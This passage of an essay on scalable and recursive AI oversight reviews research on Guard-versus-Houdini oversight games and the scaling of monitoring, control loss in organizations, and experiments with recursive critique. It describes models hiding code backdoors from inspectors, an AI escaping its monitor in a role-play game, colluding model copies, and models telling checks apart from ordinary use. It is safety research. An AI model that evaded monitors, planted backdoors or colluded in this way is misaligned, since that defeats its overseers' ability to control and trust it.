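| Each level also mends 20% of wrong judgments | 95% | 81% | 80% |
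| Each level takes a noisy vote of three | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Voting does best, but it needs three times as many independent judgments for each added level. Ten levels need 59,049 judgments at the bottom, and fifty levels need about 7 × 10²³. Reusing the same judgments would save work, but their errors would no longer be independent.

### Nested scalable oversight

These models take the error rate as given, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) makes it depend on the gap in ability between the evaluator and the system it judges. The paper studies nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

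They treat each act of oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a model trying to get past it, the Houdini. Skill in the game is measured in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the Guard has rating *E*_G and the Houdini *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of the time. Its win rate falls to about 24% if the Houdini is 200 points ahead and about 9% if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

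Each model also has a general rating and two domain ratings for each oversight game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and stands in for overall ability. The domain ratings measure the model's skill as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues assume that domain skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play the game, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when the model can't play any better. They saw all three phases in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, although some weaker models did not fit the pattern.

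A developer can cross a large gap in general ability by dividing it into *n* equal steps. The first Guard oversees a Houdini one step above it, that model becomes the Guard for the next step, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. This is the same as the chain without repair, except that smaller steps make each game easier but add more games to win.

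Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in domain skill. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of domain skill for both roles (slopes of 1). The chance of success is then

(1 + 10^((300 − 500 + 500/*n*)/400))⁻ⁿ.

The Guard is most likely to win every game with two steps. With one step, it is 300 points behind and wins about 15% of the time. With two, it is 50 points behind in each game and wins about 43% of them, so it wins both about 18% of the time. With three, it is 33 points ahead and wins 55% of its games, but it wins all three only about 16% of the time. With four, it wins all four about 14% of the time.

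Very small steps do worse still. In this example, a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, so it would win only 76% of the time even with no gap. With ten steps, each Guard wins about 70% of its games, and the whole chain succeeds only 3% of the time. The inductive argument for carrying reliability upward assumes that each generation is only slightly stronger than its overseer. In this model, small steps don't help much unless the Guard also wins almost every game against an equally capable opponent.

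If the Guard's advantage at equal ability were 800 points, it would win 99% of games against an equally capable Houdini. Over a 500-point gap in general ability, one step would then succeed about 85% of the time, and three steps, the best choice, about 93%. As games become easier for the Guard, the best number of steps approaches the gap times ln(10)/400, or about 2.9 in this case. Engels and colleagues found that a single step works best if the Guard has no advantage at equal ability.

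### The four oversight games

To see what the slopes look like for real models, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion and voting. More capable models did better in both roles, but general ability helped the villagers, who act as Guards, more than it helped the killer. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the best chain is predicted to succeed 13.5% of the time.

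In Debate, the two debaters are Houdinis, and the judge, who cannot see the source material, is the Guard. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. The predicted success rate at the same gap is 51.7%, the highest of the four but barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. A reader of the researchers' summary post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether debate is then limited by how well the judge resists deception. The results fit that explanation, since the debaters' skill hardly changed.

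In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it passes the usual tests but fails on one chosen input. A Guard then inspects the code, and the majority of its five judgments decides whether it suspects a backdoor. The predicted success rate is 10.0%. Houdinis improved faster than Guards with general ability, but only because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked at all. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. That source of improvement runs out once a model can produce a working backdoor every time, so extending the trend to much stronger models may overstate how badly Guards would do. Stronger models might, however, learn to hide backdoors better, though there was no sign of this in the models tested.

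In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped. Monitors got better at the game as their general ability rose, while the escaping AI hardly did, yet the monitor's predicted success rate is 9.4%. The monitor presumably starts so far behind that its faster improvement doesn't close the gap. The game also only requires the AI to describe an escape in a story, which is very different from carrying one out.

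In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap, because Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best beyond it. According to the summary post, the chance of success falls to almost zero for gaps of around 1,000 points.

These percentages are extrapolations, because the tested models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. At a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The predictions also assume that the straight lines continue and skill never levels off. Engels and colleagues tested each game as a single step, and they warn that mistakes at different steps may depend on one another, which could make the combined error larger or smaller. They prompted models to deceive, and a model that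 became deceptive through training might behave differently. They also describe Arena ratings as an imperfect measure of general ability.

A Guard that catches a backdoor shows that it can detect one kind of misbehavior, but the calculation treats the system it oversaw as trustworthy from then on. Whether that system ends up aligned depends on what the developers do after the Guard wins, which the games don't cover. The calculation also leaves out later repairs, because one lost game ends the chain. These simplifications could make the forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the shape of the results is more informative than the exact percentages.

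The same arithmetic applies over time. If developers repeat the whole procedure at regular intervals and any failure causes a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls by the same proportion each time. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this as a half-life. With a 10% chance of failure per run, the chance of still being in control halves after about seven runs, and with a 1% chance, after about 69. Developers can therefore lower the total risk by making each run less likely to fail or by needing fewer runs.

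### Errors in a tree of book summaries

The 2021 book-summary project by Wu and colleagues is one of the few large chains in which people checked both the separate steps and the final product. The researchers tested their models on 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which the models had seen. Two people read each book and rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. These ratings were much lower than those for any of the separate steps, which the researchers attributed to errors from every level adding up.

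The ratings missed some of this loss because people judged the higher summaries only against the lower ones. A faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get a good rating, so the ratings measured how often the model introduced new errors at each step, but not how many it passed on.

Some mistakes came from too little context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance. The model, seeing only a short passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Higher levels, reading only summaries, could correct this only if another summary contradicted it. Hints of growing love or resentment, spread over many chapters, could also disappear because no single hint was important enough to include in a summary. These errors come from dividing the task, and a better model at each step might still make them because it would not see the other chapters.

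Errors at lower levels also made the higher levels harder to judge. People agreed with one another less often when the summaries they judged from were less coherent. In the repair model's terms, a poor start may both add errors and make later levels worse at finding them. The error can then keep growing instead of settling, and the quality of the start continues to affect later levels.

Training on the whole tree did not improve the results. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books. The last of the largest models trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the previous one at every level. The researchers considered noisier judgments at higher levels, too little practice on the lowest level, a bug and chance as explanations, but did not find the cause. Training on higher levels did not repair the accumulated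 errors in this project, but the result doesn't show that such training is harmful.

The tree also lost useful details at the top. Another model answered questions about books and films better using the several summaries one level below the top than using the single final one, scoring 21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. A shorter text unavoidably loses some detail, so not all of this loss is error. An evaluator at the top who could also see the level below would still have more to check against.

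### Passing unfinished work between people

Another early experiment, Relay, used people instead of models. Ought, an organization that studied how to divide difficult thinking into small pieces, ran it alongside its software for splitting questions into trees. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Relay as a short exploratory project to see what strategies people came up with when the software did not impose a tree. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans later wrote up the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

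Each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and would have taken one participant working alone 20 to 90 minutes. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

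That success rate is hard to interpret by itself, because the participants spent only 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem on average. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a careful comparison with people working alone, and they thought practice might improve the results. Goldhaber later said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had made the task so hard.

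In the longest chain, forty-one people worked in turn on one problem and made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end. The automatic check could show that the answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and a large program, which was difficult in ten minutes. Another chain came within one part in a hundred million of the right answer and still counted as a failure.

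One participant said he spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. He also noted that finding a bug often requires understanding the whole problem as well as the code. So dividing work into small pieces may make it easier to add to than to correct. In the repair model, shorter turns and narrower views of the problem could leave the rate of new errors unchanged while sharply lowering the chance of fixing old ones.

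Some teams tried to solve this by labeling notes, cleaning up the document and writing out the next steps. A commenter suggested giving every few participants only the task of organizing what the others had written. Relay did not test this idea, but it would be a reasonable way to raise the chance of repair without giving anyone more time.

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

Researchers could test whether a chain repairs errors by starting it twice, once with accurate judgments and once with many planted mistakes. If later levels repair mistakes at a steady rate, the two error rates will move toward each other. If they stay apart, the chain is mostly passing on what it received. A few levels may be enough to see the difference, because a quarter of the gap should close at each level with the rates used above.

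Researchers would also use the planted mistakes to measure the two rates separately, counting how often each level corrects a known error and how often it overturns a judgment known to be right. They would then repeat the test on harder tasks. A repair rate that falls as tasks get harder would be a bad sign even if the total error rate still looked low. Some of the planted mistakes should be hard to notice, because a test with only ordinary errors would overstate how well the chain repairs errors from a model that hides things.

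In voting, the error that remains after adding many evaluators matters most, and whether it is small enough depends on how many separate judgments the conclusion needs. A shared error rate of 0.1% is probably harmless for a conclusion that rests on three judgments, but it can ruin about 63% of conclusions that need a thousand judgments to all be right. Comparing evaluators can't reveal this remaining error, so measuring it requires correct answers from outside, such as expert checks on a sample of judgments.

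The best single test of nested oversight is a contest between a Guard and an equally capable Houdini, repeated as models improve. In the model with slopes of 1, a chain of three steps over a 500-point gap succeeds 99% of the time only if the Guard loses such a contest about once in 780 games. If the Guard's advantage grows with general ability, later steps become safer than earlier ones and the chain can continue longer. If it shrinks, as the Backdoor Code results suggest it might for code, success at the early steps would be weak evidence that later ones will succeed.

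## What organizations show about supervision through many levels

Large organizations work as chains of evaluators. A foreman judges workers, a manager judges the foreman's reports, and a director judges the manager. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied how well the director's intentions reach the workers and the workers' knowledge reaches the director. They use the term "control loss" for the share of the director's intentions that is lost on the way down.

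### Slanted reports and bent orders

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) is an early account of how this happens. Downs, an economist, assumed that officials act at least partly in their own interest. Some want promotion, some want to keep what they have, and some are loyal to a narrow cause. All of them distort what they report upward, and under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level instead of canceling out. The people at the top then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Officials also distort orders on the way down, because each interprets them to suit himself or his section. In a tall hierarchy, what the lowest officials do may be unrelated to the goals at the top. Downs offered these claims as hypotheses, without data, and developed the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

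The economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared the problem to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he thought error would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Since error can't exceed 100%, it is more accurate to say that the part of the message that survives shrinks exponentially.

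Tullock also questioned officials' motives. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, he argued that officials advance by pleasing their superiors and so may have no reason to pass on the most accurate version. He was objecting to a flattering account of bureaucracy, in which each level passes up the best of the reports it receives until a president gets two pages that distill the work of thousands of agents. An AI assistant that summarizes a long plan for a human evaluator also chooses what to pass on, and it may have a similar bias if its training rewarded summaries that evaluators liked.

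Messages change even when nobody has a motive to change them. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1920 and 1932, people retold a passage one after another. Names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings, and some opinions were reversed, yet participants often believed they had left out only minor details. When eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

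### Williamson's limit on the size of a firm

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's results to explain why firms stop growing. A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm must eventually add a level of managers. Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In the simplest model of a chain, losses multiply, so the fraction that survives *n* handovers is *a*ⁿ. With *a* = 0.9, about 53% survives six handovers.

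He gave two reasons for the loss. Each added level means that reports going up and instructions going down are retold one more time. The person at the top also has a fixed amount of attention, and can learn about a new part of the firm only by knowing less about the old parts. Both would reduce control even if every subordinate shared the superior's goals, and conflicting goals make the loss worse.

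To find the best number of levels, let each manager oversee *s* people and count the owner as the first level. A firm with *n* levels has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers, and control loss reduces their output to (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹. Production workers earn *w*₀, and each level earns β times as much as the level below. If *P* is the price of a unit of output after other costs, profit is approximately

*P*(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *w*₀*s*ⁿ/(*s* − β).

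The firm should add levels as long as each one brings in more revenue than it costs in wages. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives

*a*ⁿ⁻¹ = (*w*₀/*P*) × *s*/(*s* − β) × ln *s*/ln(*as*).

The left side shrinks with every level and the right side does not depend on *n*, so the best number of levels is finite whenever *a* is below 1. That number grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

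Suppose each manager oversees ten people, *a* is 0.9, people at each level earn 1.5 times as much as those one level below, and a worker under perfect control would produce twice the worker's wage. Each worker costs about 1.18 wages, including a share of the managers' pay. Each worker brings in 1.31 wages with five levels, 1.18 with six, and 1.06 with seven. The five-level firm has 10,000 workers and earns a profit of about 1,360 wages. The profit falls to about 450 wages with six levels, and the firm loses about 114,000 with seven.

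If *a* rises to 0.95, the best number of levels goes from about 5.6 to about 10.9, and the firm would employ roughly eight billion people. The model therefore explains why there is a limit, but finding that limit requires a very precise value of *a*.

Giving each manager fewer subordinates might raise *a*, but it adds levels. With ten subordinates each, managers can direct 100 workers through two handovers, which leaves 81% of the intention at *a* = 0.9. With five each, they need three handovers. The taller structure is better if the extra attention raises *a* to 0.95, because 86% of the intention then remains, but worse if *a* rises only to 0.92, which leaves 78%. Designers of AI oversight face the same choice when they decide how many outputs one evaluator should cover.

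### Control that decays over time

Williamson's *a* is constant over time, but the simulation in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) lets it change. A boss asks an honest, obedient subordinate for information, receives a slightly garbled answer, and bases her next orders and questions on it. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control stayed high for a while, then collapsed suddenly and permanently at an unpredictable time. Control also collapsed in the other two runs when the researchers extended them.

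The word "inevitability" in the title overstates what the simulation shows. In an earlier version, where the subordinate's answers got worse only in proportion to the boss's questions, control varied but never collapsed. The researchers thought this unrealistic and changed the model so that bad questions did disproportionate harm, citing Bartlett's finding that people distort a message more when it seems less realistic to them. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. It still describes a plausible way for a chain to fail without dishonesty, much as the hospital manager's own oversight came back to her in the summaries she read.

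Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject an earlier model by the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, in which good monitoring stops errors from accumulating. They argue that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. As in the repair model, the argument holds only if each level sees nothing but the message from the level before.

### When supervision removes the limit

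Williamson did not explain why control falls at each level. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive the loss from people's incentives and found that it need not limit the firm's size. Mookherjee (2009) sets out their argument in a survey, *Incentives in Hierarchies*. In their model, employees prefer to work less than a full week, and a supervisor checks each of them with some probability. An employee caught working part of the week is paid only for that part, while an unchecked employee gets full pay. Supervisors are employees too, so someone has to check them in the same way.

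Suppose a full-time worker brings in 100 a week. The owner watches ten workers, who each work 90% of the time and cost 70 on average, so the firm makes a profit of 200, compared with the 100 the owner could make working alone. The owner then makes the ten workers supervisors, on the same pay, and watches them just as closely. They also work 90% of the time, which is enough to watch 90 workers as closely as the owner watched ten. The profit rises to 1,100. Adding another level in the same way gives 810 workers and a profit of 9,200, and the owner can keep adding levels without limit.

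Everyone in this firm shirks a tenth of the time, but the loss does not multiply across levels. A supervisor who shirks watches fewer people, so the firm employs slightly more supervisors to make up for it.

*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines this model with Williamson's. In the combined model, revenue depends on the efforts at every level multiplied together, so a supervisor who works 90% of the time also reduces the value of all the work done below them by 10%. The table applies this rule to the same firm, with pay and effort unchanged.

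| Levels of supervisors between owner and workers | Workers | Profit, Calvo and Wellisz | Profit, with effort multiplied as in Qian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 90 | 1,100 | 290 |
| 2 | 810 | 9,200 | −4,651 |

Qian's model multiplies people's efforts across the levels of a firm. If nobody can be induced to work all the time, the product shrinks toward zero as levels are added, so the firm has a largest profitable size. This limit disappears if people either work fully or not at all, because the firm then has everyone work fully. Mookherjee objects that Qian assumes efforts multiply without explaining why, since Qian doesn't specify what supervisors do apart from checking their subordinates.

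When an AI evaluator's verdicts train the next system, as they often do, the evaluator also defines what counts as good work. A mistake in that definition affects everything produced under it, which resembles Qian's case. An evaluator that only enforces a standard someone else has set and can test is closer to the case of Calvo and Wellisz.

Their result also depends on employees not knowing when they will be checked. If they know exactly when a supervisor is watching, they work only during those hours. Each worker then needs as many hours of supervision as hours of work, and so does each supervisor. The owner eventually runs out of time, which limits the firm's size. Random checks remove this limit because one supervisor can keep several people working.

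Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the whole result, saying that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee nevertheless outlines a proof and reports that the result survives under several more realistic assumptions, including one in which nobody can observe supervisors' effort directly and the firm judges them by their subordinates' output. He thinks economists have yet to give Williamson's intuition a satisfactory foundation. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, proposed a different foundation. In their model, the people below know more about the firm's capabilities than the owner does and can profit from that knowledge. The owner recovers part of the profit by paying them less than their work is worth, which makes the firm less efficient to a degree that depends partly on the length of the hierarchy.

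### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly. Tirole dropped that assumption in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample and counts the faulty ones, and the owner sees only how many parts arrive.

If the engineer gets a fixed salary and has no private dealings with the worker, the engineer has no reason to lie. The owner learns what the engineer learned and can pay the worker less when the count is high. But this gives the worker a reason to pay the engineer to report a low count. If the owner cannot see such payments, the engineer always reports a low count. The report is then worthless whatever the owner pays for it, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

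The result is less extreme when the owner can observe something related to quality, such as later complaints from customers, and can make the engineer's pay depend on it. Tirole thought the hidden payments would usually take some form other than money. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. There, foremen mostly sided with their workers, and management had great difficulty learning what happened in the workshops.

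In the 1986 version, as Mookherjee describes it, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The owner does best by rewarding the supervisor for evidence that the worker could have produced more, and by weakening the worker's incentives so that there is less to gain from hiding that evidence. This prevents collusion, but the worker puts in less effort. The supervisor's income also now depends on whether evidence turns up, and a cautious supervisor wants extra pay for that risk. In general, the owner still does better with a corruptible supervisor on these terms than with no supervisor.

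Whether collusion limits the size of an organization depends on its shape. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which the firm catches collusion by looking for inconsistent audits at neighboring levels. Inconsistencies become less likely as the firm grows, so the firm has a maximum size. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping areas and the firm compares their reports. That firm can grow without adding levels, and collusion does not limit its size.

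### Measurements of control loss

All of this is theory, and nobody seems to have measured Williamson's *a* directly in a working organization. Bartlett's laboratory experiments come closest. Roediger and colleagues (2014), quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, found that virtually every experiment using Bartlett's method showed more error in longer chains. But retelling a story from memory is more prone to error than most office communication, which leaves written records that people can consult.

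Field evidence suggests that the loss between levels depends on what they pass on. A study of 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments compared behavior control, in which managers watch how people work, with output control, in which they measure results. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, whereas behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to managers adapting how they supervise behavior to conditions in their own departments. It may therefore reflect sensible adaptation as well as loss, and the survey did not measure how much of a director's intention reached the workers.

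A sales figure means much the same to a foreman and a director, but each level has to reinterpret an instruction such as "be careful with customers". A chain of AI evaluators should likewise be more reliable when each level can pass on something measurable, such as whether a program passed a test, than when it passes on a general impression of quality. But people want recursive evaluation mostly for work that has no such measure.

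### What organizations do about it

Some remedies give the people at the top a second source of information. Downs thought that duplicate reporting channels and ways to bypass the middle levels look wasteful but are necessary, because without them senior officials can't tell how much the official channel distorts information. Outside auditors can similarly check the reports of internal auditors who may be protecting the staff. But Downs also proposed as a law that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another, such as the US General Accounting Office.

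Other remedies make collusion harder. Tirole argued that long relationships help supervisors and subordinates cooperate against the owner, which would explain why organizations hire consultants and move civil servants from post to post. The risk of collusion would also explain why bureaucracies rely on impersonal rules, since a supervisor with little discretion has little to offer a subordinate in a side deal. But under such rules, the organization makes less use of what the supervisor knows.

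Organizations also have to decide when to check work. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. With "police patrols", Congress routinely inspects some of an agency's activities for violations of Congress's goals. With "fire alarms", it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight because it preferred fire alarms. With fire alarms, legislators don't have to spend time on agencies that bother nobody, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding problems.

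Complaints bring in information from people outside the hierarchy, but only about harms they notice. In the hospital example, nurses would complain at once about a plan that left them without patient records on a Monday morning, but nobody would complain about an untested backup until someone needed it. Inspectors can find that kind of flaw, although if they examine one plan in a hundred, chosen at random, each flawed plan has only a 1% chance of inspection. An organization that uses both methods can save its inspections for problems that would not produce a complaint.

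### How far the analogy carries to AI

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, compare recursive critique to organizations in which managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without reviewing every complex detail themselves. They use this to support their hypothesis that each further level of critique is easier to judge. The comparison describes managers fairly, but Downs and Williamson would add that managers who work this way gradually lose touch with the details, and that the judgment may feel easy partly because the difficult parts never reached them.

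Christiano and colleagues had already noted that a team of model copies has an advantage over a human team because it has no office politics. An AI assistant has no promotion to seek and no friend on the shop floor to protect, so it lacks the motives in Tullock's and Crozier's accounts. But training can create similar ones. A model trained with rewards for its evaluators' approval has been under pressure to please them, much like an official whose career depends on a superior.

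Identical copies make collusion easier. Tirole's engineer and worker have different interests, so they need a hidden payment to keep their agreement. Two copies of a misaligned model could protect each other without any payment or message, because they have the same goals. Comparing reports, as Tsumagari's firm does, also works less well even with honest copies, because they share many errors. The one benefit is that developers who find a flaw in one copy can correct it in all of them at once, whereas a company that dismisses a corrupt foreman learns little about the other foremen.

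Williamson's firm needs many levels because a manager can attend to only a few people. Running many copies of a model mostly helps, because it loosens that limit. Covering 10,000 workers takes four handovers if each supervisor handles ten people, and two if each handles a hundred. With *a* = 0.9, the wider span raises the surviving fraction from 66% to 81%, provided that it doesn't make each supervisor less careful. Copies also make it practical to randomly check a large share of the work. But the person at the top has no more time than before, so at least one handover is still subject to the original limit.

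AI systems can also keep a full record of their communications, which few offices do. Evaluators can return to an original document instead of relying on the latest retelling, and an explicit deal between two models would leave a trace. But if the record's readers are copies of the models that wrote it, the arrangement is like having foremen audit one another. The record also can't reveal facts that never entered it, as Li and colleagues proved, or an unspoken understanding between models.

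Training might remove the conflict of interest. According to Downs, organizations prefer to recruit people who already share their goals, because changing people's deep goals is risky and expensive. Developers, however, can retrain a model's dispositions directly. If they could do this reliably, shirking and collusion would largely disappear, leaving only the honest garbling of information that Williamson describes. But the evaluators supply the training signal, so a mistake in their judgment becomes part of every copy's disposition, whereas a badly trained manager misleads only one department.

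The remedies in the economic models also work because employees have something to lose. In Calvo and Wellisz's model the employer withholds wages, and in Tirole's the owner pays for evidence. An AI model has no wages, career or legal liability, and responsibility stays with the people and companies that deploy it. A penalty in training can partly replace a lost wage, since it makes the penalized behavior less likely in future, but only for behavior that a check has caught. If the AI model can tell a check from ordinary use, it is like a worker who knows when the foreman is coming, and Calvo and Wellisz found that supervision does not scale in that case.

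## Whether judging a critique is easier than judging the answer

Reward modeling rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues extend this assumption to critiques. A person or model has to produce a critique too, so judging one should be easier than writing one, and judging that judgment should be easier still. If this holds at every level, people could supervise work far beyond their own ability by adding levels of critique until they reach one they can judge.

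A reviewer of a long mathematical proof has to check every step, but if a critique claims that step 14 divides by zero, the next judge only has to look at step 14.

The argument that critiques are easier to judge than answers works best for critiques that find something wrong. Saunders and colleagues designed four artificial tasks, including addition, in which critiques would be easier to check than answers. If a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a critique can point out that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, which is quick to confirm. When the sum is right, there is no such error to point out, and confirming a critique that approves it takes as much work as checking the sum, because every digit has to be right. In the notation of recursive reward modeling, an objection names one *y* for which φ(*x*, *y*) fails, while an approval means that φ(*x*, *y*) holds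 for every *y*. A judge can trust an approval only if the critic looked for flaws and would have reported them.

### The protocol and its controls

Wen and colleagues built their levels out of comparisons.

1. Two people or models answer a question separately, each giving their reasoning.
2. A critique compares the two answers, explains which reasoning holds up, and gives its own final answer.
3. A critique of a critique (C²) compares two such critiques, with the original answers still in view, and gives a final answer.
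4. C³ does the same with two C² judgments and everything below them.

A judge at any level can reject both inputs or accept both. In debate, by contrast, one side has to win.

Higher levels also use more work, which could improve the result even if critiquing critiques does not help. If every answer or judgment takes about the same work, C² uses five units (two answers, two critiques and itself) and C³ uses seven. The researchers therefore compared C² with a majority vote among five answers or among three critiques, and C³ with votes that used the same total work. A second control, "naive voting", counted the judgments that a level had received, without any new analysis.

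### People judging people

In the first experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators, worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. They had up to 20 minutes for each question. The same people worked at every level, so judges at higher levels were no more able than the people who wrote the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

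| Task | Answer | Critique | C² | Best vote at the same cost as C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school math | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level in every task, and rose again with C³ in the two tasks that included it, to 93.8% in math and 67.2% in English reading.

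Most of that rise came from the extra work. One question in 64 is worth about 1.6 points. C² led the best vote by at most one question in four of the five tasks, and by two or three in math. C³ led it by about two questions in math and between two and three in English. With 64 questions and accuracy near 85%, chance alone typically moves a score by four or five points. The ladder never did worse than voting, which is some evidence in its favor, but the margins are so small that repeating the experiment could easily change the result.

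The experiment also did not quite test the hypothesis, because a judge can reach the right final answer either by evaluating the critiques well or by ignoring them and solving the problem. In Chinese reading, the time per question fell from 17.8 minutes for answering to 10.3 for C², which fits the idea that the higher-level task is easier. In math, C² took 15.5 minutes and answering took 14.6, so the judges may have partly solved the problems again while looking at other people's attempts.

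Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the higher levels did well. Judges can focus on general principles instead of details, earlier critiques give them a structure to work from, and people are better at comparing two things than at rating one. If the third reason explains most of the result, a person might gain as much by carefully comparing two answers as by working at C³.

### People judging a model

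The second experiment is closer to the intended use. The same annotators judged answers and critiques written by the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The questions came from harder high-school math and an exam for English majors, and the models outperformed the annotators on both. A model wrote each answer and any critiques that came before the final judgment, and a person made only that judgment.

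| Task and model | Model's answer | Person's own answer | Person's critique | Person's C² | Person's C³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Math, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who could answer only about 39% of the questions by themselves averaged 62% when they judged the model's answers. This was better than the model's 57%, so oversight by a weaker judge helped. Further levels added little. The average was 64% at both C² and C³, and C³ scored below C² in three of the four settings.

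In ten of the twelve comparisons, the person's final answer was more accurate than the model output one level down. The average lead was about four points. People therefore did better than they would have by accepting a single model output, but the comparison omits the most important control from the first experiment, a vote among more outputs from the same model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that deferring to the model is a surprisingly strong strategy. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers and then talked with it, while others only talked with it. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but neither procedure was better overall. In a second study, participants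 checked the model's answers online, and some also followed a research guide that the model had written. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the exam questions from the 2022 experiment by Bowman's group, in which people with an unreliable chat assistant beat both unaided people and the assistant alone. On those questions, participants who talked with the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The gains could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the assistant said. That strategy stops helping once the person knows nothing that the assistant doesn't. Wen's annotators also reported more confidence at the higher levels, but given this result, rising confidence is poor evidence that judging has become easier.

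The choice of questions also favored the ladder. The researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers would have been uniform. This is sensible for studying how well people choose between different answers, but the model's errors are shared on the questions it always gets wrong. On those questions, two agreeing answers and two approving critiques would all mislead the judge.

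### Models judging models

In the third experiment, models wrote all the answers and critiques. On five sets of questions covering mathematics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and general knowledge, critiques and higher-level critiques mostly failed to beat the first answers. The researchers then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. The first critique helped on these, and the levels above it added little. On the questions about misconceptions, for example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 24.7% with its answers, 40.0% with critiques, 34.7% with C² and 37.3% with C³. Part of the gain from the first critique may come from how the questions were selected. Some probably qualified because the model had been unlucky on its first answers, so a fresh attempt would do better even without any skill at criticism.

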